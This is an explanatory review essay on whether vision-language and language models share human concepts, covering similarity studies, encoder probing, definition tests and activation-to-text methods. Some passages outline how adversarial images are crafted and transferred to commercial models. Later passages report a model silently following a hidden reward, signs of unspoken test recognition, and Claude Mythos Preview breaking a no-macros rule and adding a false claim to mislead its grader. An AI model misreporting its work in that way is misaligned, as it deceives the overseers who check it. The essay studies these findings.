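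Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that captions rarely mention what a person could do in a scene because it is too obvious to say. If so, training on captions teaches the word "chair" better than which surfaces can serve as a seat. This is evidence against fully shared concepts, since a person's concept of a chair includes what it is for. But the score measures how similar a model's answers are to people's, not how useful they are, so a model that recommends a safe wall to sit on will score badly if most people chose the bench.

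Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, made a much broader comparison, using 258 experiments from 100 papers on common-sense reasoning. The questions included what caused an event, who deserved blame and what someone was trying to do. For each experiment, they calculated R², the square of the correlation between people's average answers and a model's average answers over ten runs. An R² of 1 means the model's answers rise and fall exactly in line with people's, even if they are all somewhat higher or lower.

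On experiments with images, the best of 50 models had an average R² of 0.58. Comparing random halves of the human participants, with a correction for the smaller groups, gave 0.95. When Wu and colleagues repeated 15 experiments with new participants, the new answers matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 0.84 is probably a fairer standard, because the new participants, like a model, were not part of the original group, but it still leaves a substantial gap.

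Difficulty perceiving images is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap, because the best result on text-only experiments was almost the same, at 0.59. The gap also doesn't seem to come from models being more rational than people. In the 11 experiments with reported accuracy, people got 79% right and Gemini 73%, and Gemini's answers were more humanlike where its accuracy was higher relative to people's. Eleven experiments are too few to settle this for the other 247, many of which ask for moral or subjective judgments. A model's judgment of how much blame someone deserves can also differ from people's even if its concept of blame is much the same.

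That explanation is less convincing for physical reasoning, where there is often a right answer. It was Gemini's least humanlike topic, with an average R² of 0.33 for images and 0.24 for videos. The models in the study date from April 2024 to April 2026, so newer ones may do better. But these results and those on sitting and walking suggest that how well a model describes a scene may be a poor guide to how well it understands what the objects and people there could do next.

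## Do the models' internal representations match their humanlike words?

A model's descriptions and answers are only indirect evidence of how it represents a scene internally. Researchers have mainly investigated these representations by comparing which objects models and people treat as similar, comparing the information in the vision encoder with the model's answer, and making small changes to images to find out which features an answer depends on.

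### Which of the three is the odd one out?

In the odd-one-out task, people look at pictures of three objects and choose the one least like the other two. The third object sets the context for comparing any two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), which describes the start of a large collection of such choices, gives the example of a tomato and milk. If the third object is a table, the tomato and milk go together as food, but if it is wine, the milk may go better with the wine.

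The collection covers 1,854 objects, which can form more than a billion sets of three. People have judged about 4.7 million of these sets, and a statistical model fills the gaps. It gives each object i a list of weights xᵢ, none of them negative, on a number of dimensions. The probability that people choose k as the odd one out is then

P(k is odd) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)].

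To get xᵢ·xⱼ, we multiply the two objects' weights on each dimension and add the products. Here is an example with two dimensions and invented weights.

| Object | Food | Drink |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 1.5 | 0 |
| Milk | 1 | 1.5 |
| Wine | 0.5 | 2 |
| Table | 0 | 0 |

The sum for the tomato and the milk is 1.5. If the third object is the table, the table is the odd one out with probability 69%. If the third object is wine, the odd one out is the tomato with probability 83% and the wine with probability only 11%.

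In a real study, the software starts with random weights and adjusts them until the formula predicts people's choices well. A penalty on large weights pushes most of them towards zero, so a few dimensions are enough to describe each object. Researchers then name each dimension, such as "animal-related", by looking at the objects with the highest weights on it.

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million choices from each of two models. Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs of objects, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which can't take images, received written descriptions. They extracted 66 dimensions from each model's choices and compared them with 66 human ones. Of these, 42 of Gemini's dimensions and 31 of GPT-3.5's had a correlation above 0.4 with a human dimension. Both models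 had dimensions for animals, food and vehicles, but neither had the human dimensions for white, red and black.

This is good evidence that the models' choices are organised in a humanlike way. The dimensions also predicted 63.4% of Gemini's individual choices on new sets, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Given how consistently Gemini answered repeated questions, the best possible score was about 73.8%, so the 66 dimensions don't capture some of the structure in its choices.

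### Choices are answers too

Gemini gave its choices in writing, and the researchers extracted words such as "left" or "middle" from its replies. The method therefore still depends on words, though not on the model's descriptions of the objects. A model could recognise each object, find its name, and then compare the objects using what it learned from text. That would require visual recognition, but the humanlike similarities could still come mostly from language, and GPT-3.5's results show how much of them language alone can produce.

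Du and colleagues partly tested this with Qwen2-VL, an open model whose internal vectors they could inspect. The similarities in its written choices correlated with the human ones at 0.70, while similarities calculated from its vision encoder's output correlated at only 0.42. So the model's words were more humanlike than its encoder's output. The words could still match its internal representations, because the language part may have humanlike states that the encoder lacks. A simple comparison of vectors may also miss some of the encoder's information.

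Text-only models have some of this structure internally. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), representations from inside such models also predicted human odd-one-out choices, though less well than agreement between people would allow. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared about 4,442 concepts in people and language models. Models trained without images or other sensory data matched people on features that have little to do with the senses or movement, but not on those that do. The missing colour dimensions in GPT-3.5 fit this pattern.

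Brain scans provide evidence about people that doesn't depend on anyone's words. Du and colleagues used scans of four people who had viewed the same set of about 1,000 photographs. In a comparison of similarity patterns across the brain, Gemini's dimensions did about 85% as well as the human ones, and GPT-3.5's did about 60% as well. However, the researchers predicted each photograph's weights from CLIP, the OpenAI model that matches images with text, rather than having Gemini or GPT-3.5 process the photographs. In a second analysis, which predicted activity at each point in the brain, GPT-3.5's dimensions did 90% as well as the human ones. The visual information in that result must have come from CLIP. The scans therefore support the view that the dimensions capture something real about human perception, but they don't measure whether Gemini has similar internal states.

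### Reading the choices from activations

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, studied internal activations instead of written answers. They mainly used VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 that has no language part. For each set of three pictures, they used the activations near the end of the network to find the two most similar pictures, and counted the third as the odd one out. They did this for 20 million sets and extracted 70 dimensions from the results.

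Two experts then judged whether each dimension was about meaning, appearance or both, without being told whether it came from people or a network. People's dimensions were mostly about meaning, such as being food. The network's were more often about appearance, such as being round or green, or about both. The dimensions of four other networks also tended to be about appearance, though this tendency was weaker in CLIP, which learned from captions.

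Even dimensions that seemed to match could differ. The network had an animal-related dimension, for example, but some animals had very low weights on it, while cages and wire mesh had high ones. Cages and mesh often appear in photographs of animals, so this resembles the classifier that labelled snow as "wolf". In a sizable share of cases, people and the network made the same choice for different reasons, so matching choices are weaker evidence of matching concepts than they seem.

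Du and colleagues found the opposite tendency in GPT-3.5 and Gemini, whose dimensions were more about meaning and less about appearance than people's. The two studies used different systems and collected the choices differently, so the contrast is only weak evidence. But it would make sense if vision encoders sorted objects largely by appearance and language models sorted them largely by meaning. A vision-language model could then give humanlike answers overall even though neither its vision encoder nor its language model sorted objects quite as people do.

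Training on images might also change how the language part represents words. Roy and colleagues found that highly concrete words formed tighter clusters in the vision-language versions of Llama than in the text-only versions, but they measured this after compressing the representations into two dimensions, which can distort distances. *A failure of Imagination* gave models code for drawing shapes and tested whether their internal states contained visual information about the finished picture, such as the number of rectangles. The vision-language model's states had no more visual structure than the text-only model's. Both results could be right, because a model can learn which words refer to visible things without forming anything like a picture when it reads them.

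Odd-one-out results also depend on how researchers pose the task. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025) made models choose between an object with a unique shape and one with a unique colour. Models preferred shape more strongly with three objects than with larger sets, for no obvious reason. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) found that similarities estimated from language models' feature lists accounted for 89% of the variation in people's similarity ratings, while those estimated from the models' odd-one-out choices accounted for 69%. If a model had a single stable set of concepts, we would expect different tasks to give more consistent results.

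The test could also become less informative as developers train models to do well on it. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) aims to make models more humanlike using dimensions derived from human behaviour, and still collects the models' odd-one-out choices as written A, B or C answers. If developers train models to match people's choices, a good match is weaker evidence that the models' concepts have become humanlike in general. Similarly, CIDEr became a worse guide to accuracy when models were trained on it.

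### Pictures the encoder barely distinguishes

The second approach is to check whether the information needed for an answer ever got into the model. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched for pairs of photographs that look plainly different to people but get almost the same vector from CLIP, whose encoder many open models used. It compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. A pair qualified if its similarity was above 0.95 with CLIP but below 0.6 with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone.

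They wrote 300 simple questions about 150 such pairs, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. People answered 95.7% correctly. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both pictures, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. Of the models tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini did better than guessing, and GPT-4V was still more than 50 percentage points behind people. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which use CLIP's encoder, tended to fail on the same kinds of detail as CLIP.

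Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, showed that the encoder often keeps the difference between two pictures in a form the language part can use. When CLIP compares a picture with a caption, it uses one summary vector for the whole picture. LLaVA-1.5 uses the same encoder, with its weights unchanged, but receives 576 vectors for different patches. Li and colleagues tested both on pairs of pictures that differed only in whether one object was to the left or right of another. In one set, CLIP matched 1.9% of the pairs correctly, and LLaVA-1.5 matched 93.2%.

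To check that the patches made the difference, they trained one version of LLaVA-1.5 on the summary vector alone and another on all the patches. The first got 8.7% of these pairs right and the second got 68.9%. The encoder may therefore have kept the information that distinguishes two images even when their summary vectors are nearly identical. However, the best model that Li and colleagues tested got only half of the pairs from *Eyes Wide Shut?* right. Some of the details needed for the other half may be missing from the encoder's output, while others may be there in a form that these models don't use.

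Language can also make up for weak visual information. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) tested three CLIP-based models after stopping their image vectors from combining information in the usual way. The language part largely recovered the lost performance. Answer quality is therefore not a direct measure of encoder quality, whether the answer is good or bad.

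### Worse answers than the encoder would allow

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) studied the opposite failure, in which the encoder has useful information but the model answers badly. In one task, the first picture has one marked point and the second has four, labelled A to D. The model has to choose the matching point, such as the same leg on a different animal. The researchers also answered the question directly from the encoder, by choosing the point whose patch vector was most similar to the marked point's. The table gives their results for a model built on CLIP.

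| Task | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model, blank image | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match parts of similar objects | 38% | 30% | 30% | 25% |
| Match points in two views of a scene | 53% | 18% | 25% | 25% |
| Choose the nearer object | 85% | 62% | 62% | 50% |
| Match parts with the same use | 30% | 17% | 15% | 25% |
| Match art styles | 76% | 54% | 44% | 50% |
| Find the different 3D object | 50% | 33% | 31% | 25–33% |

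The full model did worse than its encoder on all six tasks, and the picture hardly helped on most of them. With DINOv2 as the encoder, accuracy at matching points between two views dropped even more, from 82% to 17%. Fu and colleagues found similar drops in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers had trained the encoders to work with the language part.

They also tried to locate the problem, and found that the useful information mostly survived in the image vectors as they passed through the projector and the language model's layers. Rewording the request helped very little. When they trained different parts of the model on 5,000 examples of a task, training the language model generally helped most. The language model seems to have been unable to use information available to it.

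The comparison favours the encoder, though. The researchers told the direct method where the points were and how to compare them, and they trained an extra network for the question about distance. The full model had to find the marks, understand the question and choose a letter. A person who can see that two legs match might also be confused by badly explained labels.

Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, made a fairer comparison with newer models. In one test, the first picture contained four squiggles, one of them marked, and the second contained exact copies in new positions. Qwen3-VL-8B found the copy of the marked squiggle 41% of the time. Comparing the vectors at the squiggles' positions identified it 100% of the time, but this result means little because the copies were identical pixel for pixel. Zhang therefore trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations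 just before it answered. The probe was 64% accurate, so the model had information about the right answer that it didn't express.

The failure was different when the model had to match parts of real objects, such as animals' legs. It answered 44% correctly, and the probe did no better. But a readout from the image vectors for the relevant places was about 16 points more accurate than the probe, so those vectors contained the match. The information was present early on but didn't reach the point where the model chose an answer. In the models where Zhang trained only the part that compares the two pictures, about 0.02% of the parameters, accuracy rose by 25 to 28 points, so the encoder can't have been the main obstacle.

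### How many errors come from unused information?

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how common this failure is for simple questions about colour, material and shape. In their example, a traffic light is red but the model answers "green". For each layer of the language model, they converted the image vectors covering the object into a ranking of words. If "red" consistently ranked above other colours, and a second check confirmed that the model had information about the object itself, they counted the evidence as present.

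By this measure, the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's. These figures could be too high, because a probe can falsely detect evidence. The researchers added noise to the object to test the probe on weaker evidence, and used the results to calculate lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. The bounds hold only if noisy pictures are a suitable stand-in for pictures whose evidence the model failed to encode.

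They also tried to correct the errors by increasing the language model's attention to the object, which fixed 25.2% of the errors where they had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports their diagnosis, but most of the errors remained even when the evidence seemed present. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, similarly improved models from four families by highlighting the parts of the picture that contained the evidence.

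A probe can detect information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use. In the squiggle test, Zhang removed the signal the probe had detected and, in another version, amplified it. The model's accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. The probe had found a real regularity in the activations, but the model's answers evidently didn't depend on it, at least in that form.

*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested 14 encoders and found that probes recovered counts and local structure well, but rarely produced complete answers to some of the harder tasks. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) found that encoders with better probe scores didn't reliably make better full models.

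If an encoder can't distinguish a dog facing left from one facing right, the model can't apply the concept of facing left to that picture, however well it uses the phrase in text. If the encoder does record the difference, the model may have the concept and still answer wrongly. But recording the difference isn't enough for having the concept. A photograph also records which way a dog is facing, and nobody would say that the photograph has the concept of facing left.

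A description such as "a dog facing right" doesn't show whether the model used the picture, failed to encode the direction, or encoded it but guessed anyway. A probe can help separate these cases, but researchers also need to change the relevant activations and see whether the answer changes. Methods that translate activations into ordinary text have the same problem.

### Small changes with large effects

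The third approach is to look for changes to a picture that alter the model's description but that people ignore. With an open model, an attacker can calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the answer. The attacker then repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make a chosen wrong answer more likely, while keeping every change below a small limit. The result is called an adversarial image.

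This is harder with commercial models, because outsiders can't inspect them to calculate the changes. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) designed the changes on open encoders, then tested the altered pictures on OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1. In most attempts, the models described content from a different picture that the researchers had chosen. Newer models may be more resistant, but the result shows that a model can describe ordinary photographs well while relying partly on features that people hardly notice. Because changes designed on open encoders also worked on OpenAI's models, many systems probably rely on these features.

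Such features can be meaningful. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered pictures so that a network misclassified them, then labelled them with the network's wrong answers. A picture that looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone, and it could classify many unaltered pictures correctly. The alterations must have contained patterns that help to identify cats, even though people don't use them.

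Models can also miss changes that people find obvious, such as a puma's fifth leg. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) found that they can miss a change that reverses the correct answer to a classic illusion. A model with fully humanlike visual concepts should be better at changing its description when an important feature changes and keeping it when the change is irrelevant.

One reply is that people have illusions too. In a 2018 experiment, Elsayed and colleagues showed people pictures altered to fool neural networks. When people saw the pictures for less than a tenth of a second, the alterations made them more likely to choose the wrong answer, which suggests that human vision is slightly sensitive to some of the same patterns. But people can usually look for longer, and then they still recognise an altered dog as a dog. A model can have a concept and still be fooled occasionally, but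 if it is fooled by pictures that people recognise after a proper look, that is some evidence that it uses different features from people.

Another reply is that different features can support the same concept. A blind person may recognise a dog by its bark and the feel of its coat, and a sighted person by its shape, yet both have the concept of a dog. So differences in features, including those found by Mahner and colleagues, need not be differences in concepts. But the blind person and the sighted person can usually agree about a particular dog when each has enough information, whereas a model and a person disagree about an adversarial image even when both have a clear picture. Since a shared concept must extend to unusual cases in the same way, this disagreement counts against complete sharing.

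How much a failure on adversarial images counts depends on what else the model can do. Such images are extremely rare unless someone makes them on purpose, so a model could fail on them and still sort almost every natural picture as people do. The error may also lie in recognising the picture, as when a person mistakes a wax apple for a real one. *SemVink* (2025) describes a failure of this kind with pictures whose hidden content people can find by viewing them from further away. Models missed the content at full size but could identify it once the researchers shrank the picture. They evidently had the ability to recognise it all along, but the fine detail of the larger picture kept them from finding it.

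## When is what a model says evidence of the concepts it has?

People also infer a model's concepts from text other than image descriptions, such as its definitions of concepts, its descriptions of another model's internal state, and its answers to questions about what people value. In each case, the more likely a model without the concept would be to produce the same words, the weaker the evidence.

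### Defining a concept and using it

OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, but failed to write lines that followed it. When asked about the result, it seemed to recognise that the words didn't rhyme. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that looked real only from the front.

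Their argument starts from the reason exams work for people. Let X be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of a haiku. An interpretation is a function f that gives each piece of text a 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and a 0 if it isn't. The correct interpretation is f*. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so the set of human interpretations, F_h, is small. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out all the human misunderstandings. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions S that does this:

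if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A model's interpretation may lie outside F_h, in which case the model can answer every question in S correctly and still have the wrong interpretation. Readers of image descriptions assume the interpretation lies inside F_h when they treat a good description as proof that a model sorts a scene as people do.

To test how often this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to judge whether examples fit the concept, write an example that met certain constraints, and edit a text so that it did or didn't fit the concept.

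| Task after a correct definition | Published failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether an example fits | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Write an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The published rate for judging examples is twice the share of wrong answers, so that random guessing gives a rate of 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this makes the numbers look bigger. The post halves all three rates, but according to the original table, the researchers doubled only the rate for judging examples.

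The post's objection about people is more serious. Students often memorise a definition for an exam without being able to apply it, and Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give people the same tasks. They offer examples of mistakes they think no one who understood the concept would make. That is plausible for the rhymes, but less so for psychological biases. Those examples came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum for people who wonder whether they are overreacting, and experts could easily disagree about which bias a given post shows. The critic still suspects that people would make fewer mistakes than the models did, and treats the results as some evidence that models generalise badly.

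Asking for one definition may be too short a test. The researchers therefore also required correct answers to several questions about examples, then checked whether the model could answer ten more. The extra questions helped only modestly. But if a single mistake counted as failure, the standard was very strict, since a model that is right 90% of the time would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

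### Models that reject their own examples

Disagreements about the right answer matter less if a model contradicts itself. Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to write either an example of a concept or something that wasn't an example, and later asked the same model which it was. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average. GPT-4o did so 32% of the time, so an unusual but stable idea of the concepts can't be its only problem. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before answering, contradicted itself less than 2% of the time.

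In another test, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded their own answers. The grades differed from what the researchers expected about 31% of the time. In one case, one of Anthropic's Claude models wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but did not accept that answer when grading it.

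The researchers call their rate a lower bound, because a model may also approve its own wrong answers. But they sometimes asked the model for a slightly wrong answer and expected it to reject that answer when grading. A model that accidentally wrote a correct answer and then accepted it would count as failing, even though its grade was right. This may partly explain why o3-mini did so much worse on this test than on the previous one.

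Newer models aren't clearly more consistent. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.89 when judging their own valid examples and 0.67 on their own invalid ones. The average of 0.78 matches the 2025 result on this scale, although the models and concepts were different.

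Consistency also doesn't guarantee that a model is right. The classifier that labelled snow as "wolf" could have been perfectly consistent. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared models on medical concepts and found that the more consistent ones repeated more of the mistakes that doctors had identified, even after adjusting for the models' scores on medical exam questions. This result comes from comparing only ten models, and within a single model, consistency didn't predict which concepts would cause mistakes. A model that tends to approve whatever it reads would look consistent and might also approve incomplete medical advice. Mancoridis and Hitzig say they need to separate this tendency from consistency.

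Models that write good definitions can still have trouble recognising them. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each, for example by removing "of a neural network" from the definition of a hyperparameter. All five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, were better at rejecting false definitions than at accepting correct ones, though the researchers had expected the opposite. Most tended to look for faults or even invent them. The published prompt has a place for the definition but none for the term. If the models didn't see the term, some of their rejections may have been reasonable.

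A model can also describe what to do without doing it. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) used an economic game in which sellers compete by choosing locations. GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy in 19% to 33% of cases, depending on the setup, but acted correctly in only 1 of 135. The newer GPT-5-mini acted correctly in up to 26% of cases.

A model's words can also make its abilities look worse than they are, at least in smaller models. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) found that models did better on a direct test of grammar than when answering questions about grammar in a chat. For the languages with the most training data, the gap fell from 23 percentage points in small models to 4 in large ones.

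### Turning an activation into sentences

A reader can check a definition, but not a sentence about a model's internal state, because that state is a list of thousands of numbers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that Anthropic developed for translating such lists into English. It works like this:

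1. The target model reads a text, and the researchers record its activation at one word, in a layer about two thirds of the way through.
2. A copy of the model, called the verbalizer, receives this activation in place of the vector for a word. It writes a few short passages about it.
3. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only these passages and tries to produce the original activation.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for passages that lead to an accurate reconstruction, and adjusts the reconstructor to make its output more accurate.

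If h is the original activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation, the measure of success is

variance recovered = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished systems for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the typical error is about 55% as large as the typical distance from the average, because √0.3 is about 0.55. So the passages contain a lot of information about the activation but also leave a lot out.

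This training doesn't require the passages to be true, or even readable, since the two copies could develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written from the text alone, which typically recovered 30 to 40% of the variance. In later training, a penalty kept the verbalizer close to ordinary English. The researchers then checked for a code by paraphrasing the passages, changing their order and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so they evidently depended mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

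### Testing the sentences by changing them

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model tended to end the second line with "rabbit", and the verbalizer's passages already mentioned a rabbit at the line break. To test whether this reflected a plan, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the passages, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited passages into activations, and the researchers calculated the difference Δ between them. They then changed the model's activation at the line break to

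h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the change. With a strong enough change, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and about half the time it successfully switched to the new rhyme. Some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The change might have made the word "mouse" more likely without affecting any plan. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but included a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then edited the passages to say that even numbers were penalised and changed the activation to match. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. The edit only replaced a reward with a penalty, so it didn't directly favour any particular answer. This is better evidence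 that the passages had captured something that influenced the model's choice. However, the share of even numbers depended on details such as the size of the reward, and the experiment didn't appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

The passages can also lead researchers to discoveries they can check in other ways. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, the passages mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which made the researchers suspect a fault in the training data. They later found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

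However, the passages often contain false claims. Those for the rabbit couplet quoted an earlier sentence that didn't exist, and those for a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general topic were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby words were more reliable. The reconstructions improved during training, but the rate of false claims stayed about the same.

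### Finding a state without explaining it

Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that we should expect this, because a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. Suppose a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is using it to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation, the second could be false without changing the score.

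Captions can have a similar weakness. In the study by Kapur and colleagues, captions with one false detail could still pick out their own photographs fairly well.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that reconstruction rewards truth. Removing true claims from the passages worsened reconstruction more than removing false ones. But removing false claims about related topics also worsened it more than removing false claims about unrelated topics. Šekrst and Geld reply that a score based on closeness to the text would produce this pattern, since true claims about a text are usually the closest to it. They also point out that all these claims were about the text the model had read, and none were about what the model was doing with it, which is what people most want to find out.

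The obvious reply is that editing the passages changed the model's behaviour in the predicted way. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but say the evidence comes from the model's behaviour and not from the reconstruction score. This seems right, and it suggests a test they recommend, which is to edit a passage's claim about what a state does and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, researchers can apply the change to the model and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

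Even a successful test leaves several interpretations open. The state in the reward experiment could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or just a tendency to give certain answers. More tests could narrow this down. For instance, if the state represents which numbers earn a reward, the same edit should affect what the model says when asked how the reward works. Editing a mere tendency to give even numbers wouldn't have this effect. Shared concepts depend on what a state lets a system do, so whether "belief" is the right word matters less for them.

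The problem is harder when nobody knows the right answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method to look for signs that Opus 4.6 had recognised a test without saying so. They found such signs in more than 5% of the transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those evaluations the model never mentioned being tested. Making the prompts more realistic tended to reduce the signs, as expected. But Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that responds only to artificial wording would show the same drop. Because artificial wording and tests usually occur together, genuine requests that happen to read like exam questions could help to separate the two.

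### Knowing what people value

Language models also talk fluently about right and wrong, and some people see this as good news for AI safety. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Eliezer Yudkowsky, had long argued that human values are too complex to specify easily. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, someone wishes their mother were out of a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it.

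Matthew Barnett argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 should reduce this worry. GPT-4 can usually tell a rescue from a disaster, and it takes into account the intention behind a request. Barnett acknowledges that understanding human values wouldn't be enough, because an AI could understand them and still lie about them or stay silent. But people can ask GPT-4 to judge an outcome, and he thinks its answers are about as good as a person's. If so, specifying human values is easier than many people expected, even if GPT-4 doesn't care about those values.

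A common reply, "the genie knows but doesn't care," is that the main difficulty was always getting an AI to pursue human values. A system whose only goal was to make paperclips could predict people's moral judgments perfectly and ignore them. This reply limits what Barnett's narrower claim about specifying values implies for safety, but it doesn't refute the claim.

Critics also doubt that GPT-4's judgments are good enough for a powerful system to optimise. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary situations, such as what to do when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. A powerful optimiser would search for whatever gets the highest rating, including strange outcomes that nobody had considered. A judge that is right about 99% of plans is still wrong about 10,000 in a million, and a system that looks for the highest-rated plan may well choose one of those. People also disagree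 about what the right answers are, because the values people express now may differ from those they would hold after much more thought.

So a model can have a concept of harm but apply it badly in unusual cases, and it can apply the concept well without acting on it. The reward experiment shows the second case in a harmless setting. When asked for an odd number without the line of code, Opus 4.6 always gave one, so it could evidently understand the request. But it almost always gave an even number when the line was included.

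Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a more worrying example from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had instructions not to use macros, a kind of shortcut in code, but it used one and added a line stating that it hadn't. The verbalizer's passages described this line as a way to mislead whoever was grading the work. Even without those passages, the code shows that the line was false, so the model wrote the right words about a rule it had broken.

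Understanding might still make good behaviour more likely. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that today's AIs need to understand helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty very early, and argues that this makes these concepts more likely to shape the AIs' motives. By contrast, evolution couldn't make our ancestors care about genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. This is a reason for some optimism, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is.

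A model's answers about values are good evidence that it has some concept of those values, especially if the answers hold up under detailed questioning. They are much weaker evidence about its motives, because developers train models to give answers that people approve of. A model that cared about people and one that didn't could both learn to give those answers, so the answers do little to distinguish between them.

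### Is using words part of having the concept?

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists would object to treating words only as evidence for something else. In "Meaning without reference in large language models" (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a concept's meaning comes largely from its relations to other concepts. A debt, for example, is a debt because of its connection to lending, owing and repaying, and it doesn't have to look like anything. On this view, if a language model's internal states have the right relations to one another, the model has at least part of the concept, even if it has never seen the world.

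Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had argued the opposite in a 2020 paper. They define meaning as the relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate, and argue that a system can't learn that relation from the form of words alone. They imagine two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns so well that it can take one person's place. Then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to defend herself with sticks. The octopus knows nothing about bears or sticks, so it can't give useful advice.

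Later work continues this dispute. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) argues that critics who require "grounded meaning" are applying the standards of their own theories, and that language models have shown what language has always been. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating models as human, describes the opposing views, including the view that language models have only "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that allow useful predictions without a grounded understanding of concepts.

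Bender and Koller's argument doesn't apply directly to vision-language models, because these learn from pictures as well as words. Even for text-only models, the evidence is mixed. Today's models can give sensible advice about bears, but they have read far more about bears than the octopus had. The gaps that Xu and colleagues found in text-only models suggest that words can provide a large part of many concepts but a smaller part of those tied to the senses, such as red.

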